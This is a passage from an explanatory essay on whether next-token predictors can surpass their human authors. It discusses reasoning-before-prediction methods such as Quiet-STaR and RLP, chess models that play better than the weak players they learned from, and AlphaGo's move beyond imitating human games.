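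The first is long-term memory of the training text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while the training text for the model Llama 3 contained as many as 15 trillion. Many readers never learned or have forgotten how to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a large model will probably predict "Tupelo". One analysis of reading times found that proper names were much more predictable for models than for readers, and that the mismatch was worse for larger models.

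The other is short-term memory of the text so far. Readers soon forget the exact words of earlier pages, whereas a model keeps unfading representations of every word, within a very large limit. It can easily predict the return of a minor character in a long Russian novel. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, while people predict them much less accurately. In several studies, limiting a model to recent words, or making it favour them, made its probabilities match human reading times better.

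Neither kind of memory is the same as following an argument. A model that has memorized more names than any reader and retains everything on the page will lower its loss on many tokens, even if it can't draw conclusions from the text.

Models gain more than memory as they grow. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with people's deliberate guesses instead of their reading times. Their data came from a cloze task, in which at least 100 people had continued each of 3,085 unfinished sentences with one word. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, favoured "swarm" and "bee", followed by what were probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

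Larger models matched people's answers better, the opposite of the recent trend for reading times. They also relied less on which words commonly occur together and more on meaning. The match was still loose, with a correlation of 0.49 between the best model's probabilities and the share of people who gave each answer. A word that three quarters of people wrote got a probability of only about 0.25. The mismatch doesn't make the model a worse predictor of real text, because authors often don't write the word that most readers would guess.

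### How a model wins on average

Shlegeris and colleagues expected their result to surprise people who had seen GPT-2's writing. They explained that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to cover all the plausible ones and uses part of its capacity on details of wording that readers wouldn't notice when judging whether a text makes sense.

The averaging in log loss makes the difference larger. Reasoning would hardly improve a good guess about most tokens. Suppose the argument of a 100-token passage depends on five tokens, such as a "not", a number or the name of a theorem. The other 95 depend on grammar, phrasing and common knowledge. A careful reader follows the argument and gives each of the five a probability of 0.95, but she is a poor judge of phrasing and loses 4 bits on each of the others. A model gives each of the five a probability of only 0.25 but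 loses 3 bits on each of the others.

| Predictor | Loss on each of the 95 | Loss on each of the 5 | Average loss per token, in bits | Chance of sampling all 5 correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 4 | 0.07 | 3.80 | 77% |
| Model | 3 | 2 | 2.95 | 0.1% |
| Model that can't follow the argument at all | 3 | 13.3 | 3.51 | practically none |

The model wins easily, though it would write all five important tokens correctly only once in a thousand attempts. The model in the last row also wins, though it gives each of the five only one chance in 10,000. Real passages don't divide this neatly, but the example shows how GPT-2 could be superhuman at its training task and still write and reason poorly. Beating people on average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow the people it predicts.

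The first model in the table could still save 10 bits on those five tokens, so training rewards it for learning to follow the argument. Whether it can learn this depends partly on how much it can calculate before each token arrives.

### Stopping to think

A standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. It does as much to predict "ing" after "the person is run-" as to predict the first word of the next step in a proof, even if that step took the author a day. The model can reuse what it computed while reading earlier tokens, but it can't do extra calculation for a hard one. A larger network does more calculation per token, but the increase is the same for easy and hard tokens.

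In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, to write a short hidden thought after every token. At each position the model writes several candidate thoughts between two special markers, and after each thought it predicts the next few tokens of the real text. A small added network sets how much weight to give the prediction made with the thought and the one made without it. Training makes a thought more likely if it gave the real text a higher probability than the other candidates did on average.

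After this training on technical web pages, the model's predictions improved very little on average. The improvement was mostly on difficult tokens, such as the name of the applicable theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a chemistry answer about magnesium nitride, the model generated part of the reaction's equation as an intermediate step, then gave more probability to the real continuation, that the compound forms when the metal is heated.

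The training also helped with questions the model had not been trained on. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on general web text helped less, raising the two scores to 8.1% and 42.6%.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from generating thoughts. A thought adds computation but no new information about the author, so it can reduce the gap between the model's loss and the author's entropy, but not the entropy itself. *Quiet-STaR* works because real models are far from perfect and can use thoughts to split a calculation that is too long for one pass through the network into smaller steps. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), tries to keep the benefit without the extra computation by training the model in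 stages until it predicts tokens in the ordinary way.

### Rewarding thoughts for what they predict

Two methods from 2025 let the model think for much longer. Both use reinforcement learning, but the score comes from existing text, so they fall between ordinary prediction and the reward-based training used for reasoning systems.

In the first, the model reasons step by step, then names the next token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 if it doesn't. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, applied this to a model with 14 billion parameters, using 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. They first removed the tokens that a small model found easy to predict, since reasoning about those would waste effort. They then measured how often the model's top choice was right on 200 held-out samples, grouping the tokens by how uncertain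 the original model had been about them. Even the "easy" group leaves out the tokens that the original model was nearly sure of.

| Method of prediction | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answering directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| Newly trained model, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

Reasoning before each guess made the original model much less accurate, even though its developers had already trained it to reason about problems. It had to learn a different kind of reasoning to guess how a document continues. After the new training, its accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points above direct prediction in every group of tokens, a relative gain of 16% on hard tokens and 8% on easy ones. Its accuracy matched that of a 32-billion-parameter model answering directly. But all the text was mathematical,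 and the scores count only whether the model's top choice was correct, so they don't show how much the log loss fell.

The second method, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses log loss itself as the reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, score each thought as

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

where p is the model's probability after the thought, and p̄ is the probability given without any thought by a slightly older, averaged copy of the model. If a thought raises the probability of the real token from 0.1 to 0.4, it earns 2 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, it costs 1 bit. On average over the data, the reward equals the reduction in log loss that the thought brings, so the method needs no answer key and works on any text.

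Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model. Its perplexity fell from 5.83 to 4.48 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, a reduction of 0.38 bits per token, and from 2.91 to 2.36 on a collection of reasoning problems, a reduction of 0.30 bits. These are large improvements, but they are measured against the original model, not one given the same amount of further ordinary training. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether prediction improved on the tokens that an argument depends on.

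Across a set of mathematics and science tests, the base model averaged 34.2%. Further ordinary training with about the same total computation as *RLP*, but on 35 times as much text, raised this to 38.0%, while *RLP* raised it to 43.4%. *RLP* still reached 42.1% when it used only ordinary web pages. The reasoning the model learned for predicting text therefore also helped it answer questions.

In the published examples, much of this reasoning concerns how people write. In one, the model of Dong and colleagues has to continue a lesson on the length of vectors after the words "we can go over some". Its reasoning covers the candidates "examples", "steps" and "methods", how teaching materials usually proceed, and the formatting of the headings. In an example from *RLP*, about a news item on a school ornament competition, the reasoning is that the article is listing contest rules and that the neutral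 tone should continue. Such reasoning is sensible because the reward is the same for a bit saved on phrasing as for a bit saved on the argument, so extra time can improve surface imitation too.

### Reconstructing the author's thinking

A different approach is to reconstruct the thinking that an author left out of a text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web text as a compressed version of a much longer human thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read mathematical web pages a few sentences at a time and write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages and these reconstructed thoughts. Unlike the thoughts in *Quiet-STaR* and *RLP*, these come from a model that has already seen the passage it is explaining.

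On MATH, a set of competition problems, TinyLlama scored 5.7% after repeated training on the pages alone and 25.4% after training with the thoughts. Training on about 17 times as much different text, without thoughts, raised its score to only 11.2%. When GPT-4o-mini instead rewrote the pages with the reasoning worked into the text, TinyLlama scored 19.4%, so part of the benefit came from keeping the thought separate from the passage it explains.

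Similar training may carry over between subjects. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025), a model trained on legal texts with reconstructed thoughts improved by 4.3 points on science and mathematics questions.

Much of TinyLlama's gain could come from GPT-4o-mini's ability, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the thoughts limits how good the final model can become. So they also trained TinyLlama on some initial examples from GPT-4o-mini and then had it write its own thoughts. It wrote four candidates for each passage, and a weighted draw favoured those that were simple and made the passage more probable. A new copy of the model then trained on the selected thoughts and wrote the next set. Over at least three rounds, predictions of held-out text and MATH scores both improved, although the pages used for training stayed the same.

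### Time and the predictor ceiling

These results suggest that the predictor ceiling depends on time to reason as well as on the network. With time to reason, a model of 14 billion parameters predicted as accurately as one more than twice its size. Ranard's models in 2026 also predicted the ends of equations better when they reasoned for longer. A model that can't follow a mathematician's proof in one pass per token might follow more of it if it can reason before predicting.

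Thinking before predicting takes a lot of computation. To train on a single token, *RLP* has the model write 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens in all, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues used only one randomly chosen token per document. In their tests, raising the limit on each thought from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens increased the average score from 38.9% to 42.2%, but doubling the limit again added almost nothing. It makes sense to think only about tokens where thinking helps, but the model in *Quiet-STaR* couldn't choose when to think, and Dong and colleagues needed a second model to pick out the hard tokens.

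Even after reasoning, Dong and colleagues' model got about three quarters of the hard tokens wrong. Some of those must have been free choices by the author that no amount of reasoning could predict, and others may have needed better reasoning than the model had. The accuracy figures don't separate the two, so they don't show how much accuracy could still improve.

More time to think also doesn't change the fact that training rewards the model for agreeing with the author. Correct reasoning increases the reward on average if the author is usually right, but when the author makes a mistake, the model gets more reward for predicting it than for avoiding it.

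## Chess models trained only on weak players

A model that has learned its authors' mistakes doesn't have to repeat them. Under greedy decoding, it leaves out any mistake that is less common than the correct choice. Chess is convenient for measuring how much this helps, because chess sites give every player a rating. Researchers can train a model only on players below a certain rating and then rate the model on the same scale.

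In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on weak players' games from Lichess, a free chess site. They call it "transcendence" when a model trained only to imitate a set of authors scores higher than the best of them.

### Three models and their ratings

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The average player is rated around 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%.

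They trained a 50-million-parameter network, ChessFormer, on each set. It read games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learned to predict the next character. The strings included each game's result but not the players' ratings. The network had no access to the rules or a board, so it had to infer from the text where the pieces stood and which moves were legal.

Zhang and colleagues rated the models by having them play weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish. They first had Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against bots of known strength, which gave ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, losing any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

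At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy decoding, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against a player rated 1000, the strongest the first model learned from. These two models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, reached about the level of those players but didn't surpass them at any temperature.

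Ratings like these are rough. The estimate for Stockfish's level 1 has a margin of error of 45 points either way, and *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) warns that ratings from different chess papers and online platforms can't be compared fairly. A gain of about 500 points is too large for these problems to explain, but the second model's gain of about 200 points is less certain.

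### Why the most common move can beat every player

Zhang and colleagues also proved when this can happen. Suppose there are k authors, and author i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). If each author is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator of the whole collection learns the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Write R(f) for the average score of moves drawn from f over a set of test positions. Transcendence means that the model's R is greater than the largest R(fᵢ). For a perfect imitator that samples at temperature one,

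R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In this setting, plain sampling therefore never beats the best author, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

Greedy decoding can beat the best author. The second result is that if greedy decoding does, so does sampling at every temperature below some point. Whether greedy decoding beats the best author depends on how the authors' errors are distributed. Suppose that in a given position each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six wrong moves, each 10% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the right move, because that move is the most common. If the players instead all make the same mistake 60% of the time, greedy decoding always makes that mistake.

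| Temperature | Right move, if errors are spread over six moves | Right move, if everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a short account of the same study, compares the model to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players. Before each move, everyone shouts a suggestion, and the beginner plays the loudest one. Each player in the audience blunders once or twice a game, but most of them rarely blunder at the same moment, so the beginner plays better than anyone in the audience.

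The players in the table could all be the same person. If someone usually knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, a model can learn from their games to play without the lapses. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single author who plays perfectly apart from random errors. Several players are necessary when each person's mistakes are consistent. Suppose one player finds the right move 45% of the time and otherwise always brings out the queen too early, while another finds it 45% of the time and otherwise always pushes the wrong pawn. A greedy model of either player alone makes that player's usual mistake every time. In their combined games, the right move is still played 45% of the time but each mistake only 27.5%, so a greedy model of both always plays the right move.

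The last proof concerns specialists. For example, ten players might each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and pick at random among 20 legal moves everywhere else. Each player would be right 14.5% of the time overall. In any position, one player makes the right move and the other nine guess, so the right move gets 14.5% of the combined probability and every other move gets 4.5%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable move, so it is always right.

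ChessFormer doesn't fit this theory exactly. After about move 15, nearly every position in a game is new, so there are no recorded moves from which to take a majority. The model has to predict what weak players would do from games that were similar in relevant ways, which takes some understanding of chess. The majority is also taken over characters rather than moves. If 40% of players would move a pawn to e4, 35% a knight to f3 and 25% a knight to c3, the most common first character is the N for knight, and the model plays Nf3 even though e4 is the most common move.

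### Fewer blunders

The auditorium story implies that most of the gain comes from a few critical moments. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 100 games, averaging 38 moves each, between the model trained on the weakest players and Stockfish level 1. At every move, they also sampled 100 moves from the same model at temperature one and used full-strength Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

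Playing at near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average. It made little difference in many positions but added more than five percentage points in some. In one position, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every reply except moving the rook to e4 loses heavily. At higher temperatures the model sometimes plays one of the losing replies, but as the temperature falls it settles on the rook move.

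Even at its best, the model chose the same move as Stockfish, a strong chess engine, only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature one. Its rating rose mainly because it made fewer blunders that lost games.

### Why the third model stopped at 1500

If voting removes mistakes, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 should also have surpassed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games weren't varied enough. In their view, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Players rated 1500 make fewer careless mistakes than players rated 1000, so a vote has fewer to remove, and voting can't supply knowledge they all lack.

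To test this, they took a million games from each training set and found about 3,000 positions per set that came up more than 100 times. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the players' moves and divided it by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. As they had predicted, the average was highest for the set limited to 1000 and lowest for the set limited to 1500.

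This evidence is fairly weak because it compares only three training sets, and the positions that come up 100 times are mostly openings, with some from the start of the middlegame and some endgames. Entropy also doesn't distinguish errors from differences in taste. Players who choose freely among six good openings have high entropy, but they make no errors for a vote to correct. How well a vote works depends on how often the best move is also the most popular one, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure.

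Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't play much better than 1500 whatever it learns from. That would be a predictor ceiling rather than an author ceiling, and it would explain why all three models ended up near the same rating. Frisoni and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They started with the three ChessFormers and a fourth model of the same size, which another researcher had trained on Lichess games without a rating limit. They then trained copies of each model further on the games of individual grandmasters. Among the ChessFormer copies, those from models with a higher rating limit were only a little stronger, but copies of the fourth model were much stronger. So a network with 50 million parameters can play better if it is first trained on better games, unless another difference in the fourth model's training explains the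 gap.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion games in which both players had ratings of at least 1800. In a match against the ChessFormer limited to 1500, it won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. The stronger players in its training data are probably part of the reason, but it also had four times as many parameters, and a program kept it from playing illegal moves.

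Training on stronger players seems to help less as the players improve. When Badanin raised the minimum player rating by 400 points, to 2200, and continued the training, the model's rating rose by only 53 points, from 1837 to 1890. The model's ratings are on a scale set by Stockfish rather than by human players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that imitators that don't look ahead do progressively worse against stronger people, even when they always play their top move.

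### Mistakes that everyone makes

The idea for ChessFormer came from Maia, a set of nine networks trained to predict the moves of Lichess players at different levels. According to Zhang and Malach, the weakest network learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had also noticed this. They wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing it is more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because the committee averages out its members' individual mistakes.

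They added that Maia still makes many human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Some blunders are therefore tempting moves that many players fall for, rather than random errors, and a vote among those players would choose them.

In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 tested three of the Maia networks on 20,552 puzzles. The networks had learned from players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900. In each puzzle, the network had to find the winning move in a position from a real game. Counting a puzzle as solved if the first move was right, jk_182 found performance ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. In most positions the blogger had looked at earlier, the networks either all found the right move or all made a mistake.

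An increase of 800 points in the authors' strength raised the networks' performance on puzzles by only 24 points. This may be partly because players at all these levels overlook the same things. The networks also chose each move without calculating ahead, which may have made some tactics impossible for them to find. The puzzle scores fit both explanations.

The distinction between individual and shared mistakes is much older than language models. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post that made the case for voting before ChessFormer existed, describes a contest at a fair in 1906, where the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post concludes that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of its individual members. A commenter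 objected that superhuman reasoning is then possible only to the extent that people's errors are noise rather than bias, and that most of the error could be bias. If everyone at the fair had believed that oxen weigh half what they do, the median guess would also have been about half the true weight.

Slips in arithmetic mostly differ from person to person, but popular misconceptions are shared by definition, and lowering the temperature makes a model repeat them more reliably. For many questions, nobody knows whether individual or shared errors are more common in human writing.

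Voting also discards rare right answers, such as a winning sacrifice that only one player in ten sees. Another commenter on the forum post mentioned a venture capital firm that refused to invest in a company if all its partners were in favour, because it believed the best investments don't look good to everybody.

Frisoni and colleagues believe that something like this happens in chess models trained on everyone's games. They argue that such models play in a "mode-averaged" way that blurs individual styles and suppresses rare but effective ideas. They instead trained a separate copy of a model on each grandmaster's games and combined the five strongest copies, using a small network to decide which to rely on in each position. The combination did better against Stockfish than models trained on pooled games. This is evidence that pooling weakens play, but it doesn't show that it does so by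 suppressing rare brilliant moves.

Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on ordinary language. They asked models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answers improved as the temperature fell. The test shows that removing noise helps with language, but not that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text, since the researchers had no scores for those people.

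### Pooling what different authors know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform all the people it imitates. In denoising, it removes errors that differ between authors, as ChessFormer did through voting. In selection, it answers each question as the authors who know the subject would, so a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky even though different people wrote about each. In generalization, it combines facts from different authors to answer a question that none of them could.

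To study these separately, they needed facts that weren't in any model's training data. They kept the structure of a database of real facts but had GPT-4o-mini replace every name with an invented one. The new database had about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". They created artificial experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, and had them write millions of short paragraphs. They trained small language models on this text.

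**Denoising.** Each expert knew a random fraction of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest, such as the wrong place of death. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature one, its accuracy was close to the experts'. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the true answer and about 80 gave false answers that were scattered, so the true answer was the most common unless at least 20 experts happened to share the same false one.

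**Selection.** Abreu and colleagues next divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more accurate in some clusters than in others. They also varied how strongly the experts kept to the clusters they knew. When there were enough experts and they mostly kept to those clusters, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Selection can work even at temperature one. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions, each scores 50%. If the two wrote equal amounts about each subject, a perfect imitator of their text would also score 50%, as the theorem about averages requires. But if each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, the imitator would give the specialist's answer 90%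 of the time and would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every author is equally likely to have written about every subject. The imitator is still only as good as its training text, which is also right 82% of the time. The text is better than either author because people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two authors a and b, plain sampling can beat both only if

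E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an author does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the author wrote, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the author who knows more about a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

**Generalization.** In the last experiment, each expert knew a single cluster of facts, and the test questions required two facts from different clusters. For example, a question might ask which award a film's screenwriter received, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows which awards that writer won. To teach the model the form of these questions, Abreu and colleagues included 80,000 two-step facts whose parts both belonged to the same expert.

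They had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. A model can memorize each two-step fact separately, or it can memorize the single facts and learn to combine them. If it tends toward the simpler solution, it should start combining once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed amount of extra learning that combining requires. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and at most 54,500 single facts.

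The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the two-step questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and training on more varied phrasings of the single facts raised it to 37%. In preliminary tests, larger models did only slightly better.

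Accuracy improved most, to over 60%, when the model wrote down the intermediate answer, such as the screenwriter's name, before the final one. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because each step then requires a fact that some expert knew.

### What a vote can't supply

In these experiments, the models did better than the best single author in their training data. ChessFormer played hundreds of rating points better than any player it was trained on, and the models of the invented world could correctly state far more facts than any one expert could. The generalization experiment produced correct answers that no expert knew, though the training text contained all the necessary facts and examples of how to combine them.

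None of these results required a model to predict anyone more capable than itself. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model could produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Abreu and colleagues say that their three categories leave out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that nobody who wrote its training data had. Voting on the moves of 1000-rated players can bring out the best idea that many of them share, but not an idea that none of them would have had.

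A model that continues a great mathematician's proof has nearly the opposite problem. The mathematician already makes few mistakes. Learning from other mathematicians would help the model avoid algebra mistakes and recall theorems from neighbouring fields. But the decisive step may be one that hardly any of them would think of, and the model would have to give that step a high probability to write it.

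## Go and chess networks that predict stronger players

A model that could reliably predict the decisive steps of a great mathematician's proofs could find such steps itself, so it would be about as good as the mathematician. Yudkowsky made the same argument about chess in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). If he could predict every move a better player would make, he could play at least as well by making those moves himself. He would need more than the other player's skill, because he would also have to predict that player's mistakes.

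A predictor only has to give probabilities for the possible moves, and it can do that well without knowing which one a strong player will make. So a weak player may be able to predict a strong one, even though the puzzle seems to show otherwise.

### Forecasting Kasparov's moves

Yudkowsky was a very weak player who averaged perhaps two games a year. He could still tell that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov wouldn't allow checkmate on the next move. Forecasts like these are well calibrated if moves given a probability of 10% happen about one time in ten. Even a forecaster with no idea which move Kasparov will choose can be calibrated. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves and the forecaster gives each a probability of 1/37, exactly one of the 37 will happen, as the forecast implies. The forecaster's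 loss is then 5.2 bits per move. Knowing more chess gradually lowers the loss, and the forecaster never has to be sure of the move.

Yudkowsky then imagined a computer that played chess by choosing moves at random, with the probabilities he had assigned to Kasparov's moves. He called it RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". RYK is a predictor sampling at temperature one, and it would play much worse than Yudkowsky because it would often choose a move other than the best one he saw, which he would always play.

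For example, suppose Yudkowsky narrows Kasparov's move down to three candidates and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If he is well calibrated, his favourite is Kasparov's move 40% of the time. RYK chooses at random using those probabilities, so it matches Kasparov's move with a probability of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 34%. Greedy decoding, which always plays the favourite, would raise this to 40%, but it wouldn't add any knowledge of which candidate was right.

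When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, there is usually a reason Yudkowsky missed, but when RYK makes one, it is usually a blunder. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same comparison between IBM's Deep Blue and an imaginary "RandomBlue". An opponent would give the same probabilities for either program's next move, but would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

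The outcome of a game can be much easier to predict than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would make the same forecast of the next move for either player, but he still expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, when he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns.

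Strictly speaking, these beliefs are inconsistent. The probabilities of the individual moves determine the probability of every complete game, so someone who could multiply Yudkowsky's forecasts together would find many games in which Kasparov blunders and loses. Yudkowsky can hold both beliefs because he can't do that calculation. A language model could have the same inconsistency. It might give Kasparov a 95% chance of winning when asked, but have him play like RYK when it writes the game out move by move.

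### AlphaGo's imitation of strong amateurs

Go became the best-known test of such a predictor. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Its first component was a network trained to imitate people, using 28.4 million positions from the games of strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. These players ranked from 6 to 9 dan, with higher numbers for stronger players. The network gave a probability to every legal move, and training raised the probability of the move the person had played, as in next-token prediction.

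The most accurate version picked the human move 57.0% of the time on positions it hadn't seen. The best result from any other research group was 44.4%. The version that AlphaGo used in matches was smaller and faster, and scored 55.4%.

Silver and colleagues also had the imitation network play on its own, without searching through possible continuations before each move. In a tournament of Go programs, it earned a rating of 1517. Pachi, a program that had reached 2 dan on KGS, was rated 1298, and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan, was rated 1929. The network won 55% of its games against Pachi and 8% against Crazy Stone. Converting program ratings into human ranks is rough, but the network seems to have played below even the weakest people it had learned from.

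The network's accuracy at predicting moves did not reliably indicate how well it played. A larger network matched 55.9% of moves, compared with 55.4% for a smaller one, and won 67% of their games. But when the researchers cut the input features describing the board from 12 to 4, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.6%, while the share of games won against the same opponent fell only from 30% to 25%.

AlphaGo became far stronger than its imitation network by adding reinforcement learning and search. A copy of the network, trained further on the results of games against its earlier versions, beat the original in more than 80% of games. With search and a second network that estimated who was winning, AlphaGo reached a rating of 2890 on a single machine. A version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international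 titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

The search still used the imitation network to suggest moves, and it worked better with that network than with the stronger one trained on rewards. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one. The search can examine a strong player's move if the network gives it enough probability, even when it isn't the network's first choice. Similarly, a model that gives a mathematician's decisive step a probability of 5% would rarely write it, but could find it if it could make and check many attempts.

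### A worse predictor that played better

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, it used its network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game.

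The network was therefore always predicting a player better than itself, the same network with time to look ahead. Better predictions made the search stronger, which gave the network a better player to predict. No fixed author's skill limited the network, but the process needed the rules of Go to determine who had won.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in those games and was better than the self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves. But when each network guided a search, the self-taught player was stronger within 24 hours of starting to train.

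*A ceiling for human expertise* notes that AlphaGo Zero never agreed with professionals on more than about half of their moves, and suggests that this may have implications for human expertise in general. The figure shows that agreement with experts stops measuring skill once a player is better than they are. It doesn't mean that professionals are wrong half the time, because some of the disagreements must have been between equally good moves.

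Silver and colleagues wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. AlphaGo Master began by imitating people, but it passed that ceiling after its training changed to nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero's. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games and later lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero.

The network also played worse than the searching player it was trained to predict. The larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search.

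### Chess without search

A larger experiment, in chess, tested how well a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games between people on Lichess. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict these estimates, and then had the networks play whichever move they rated highest.

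| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

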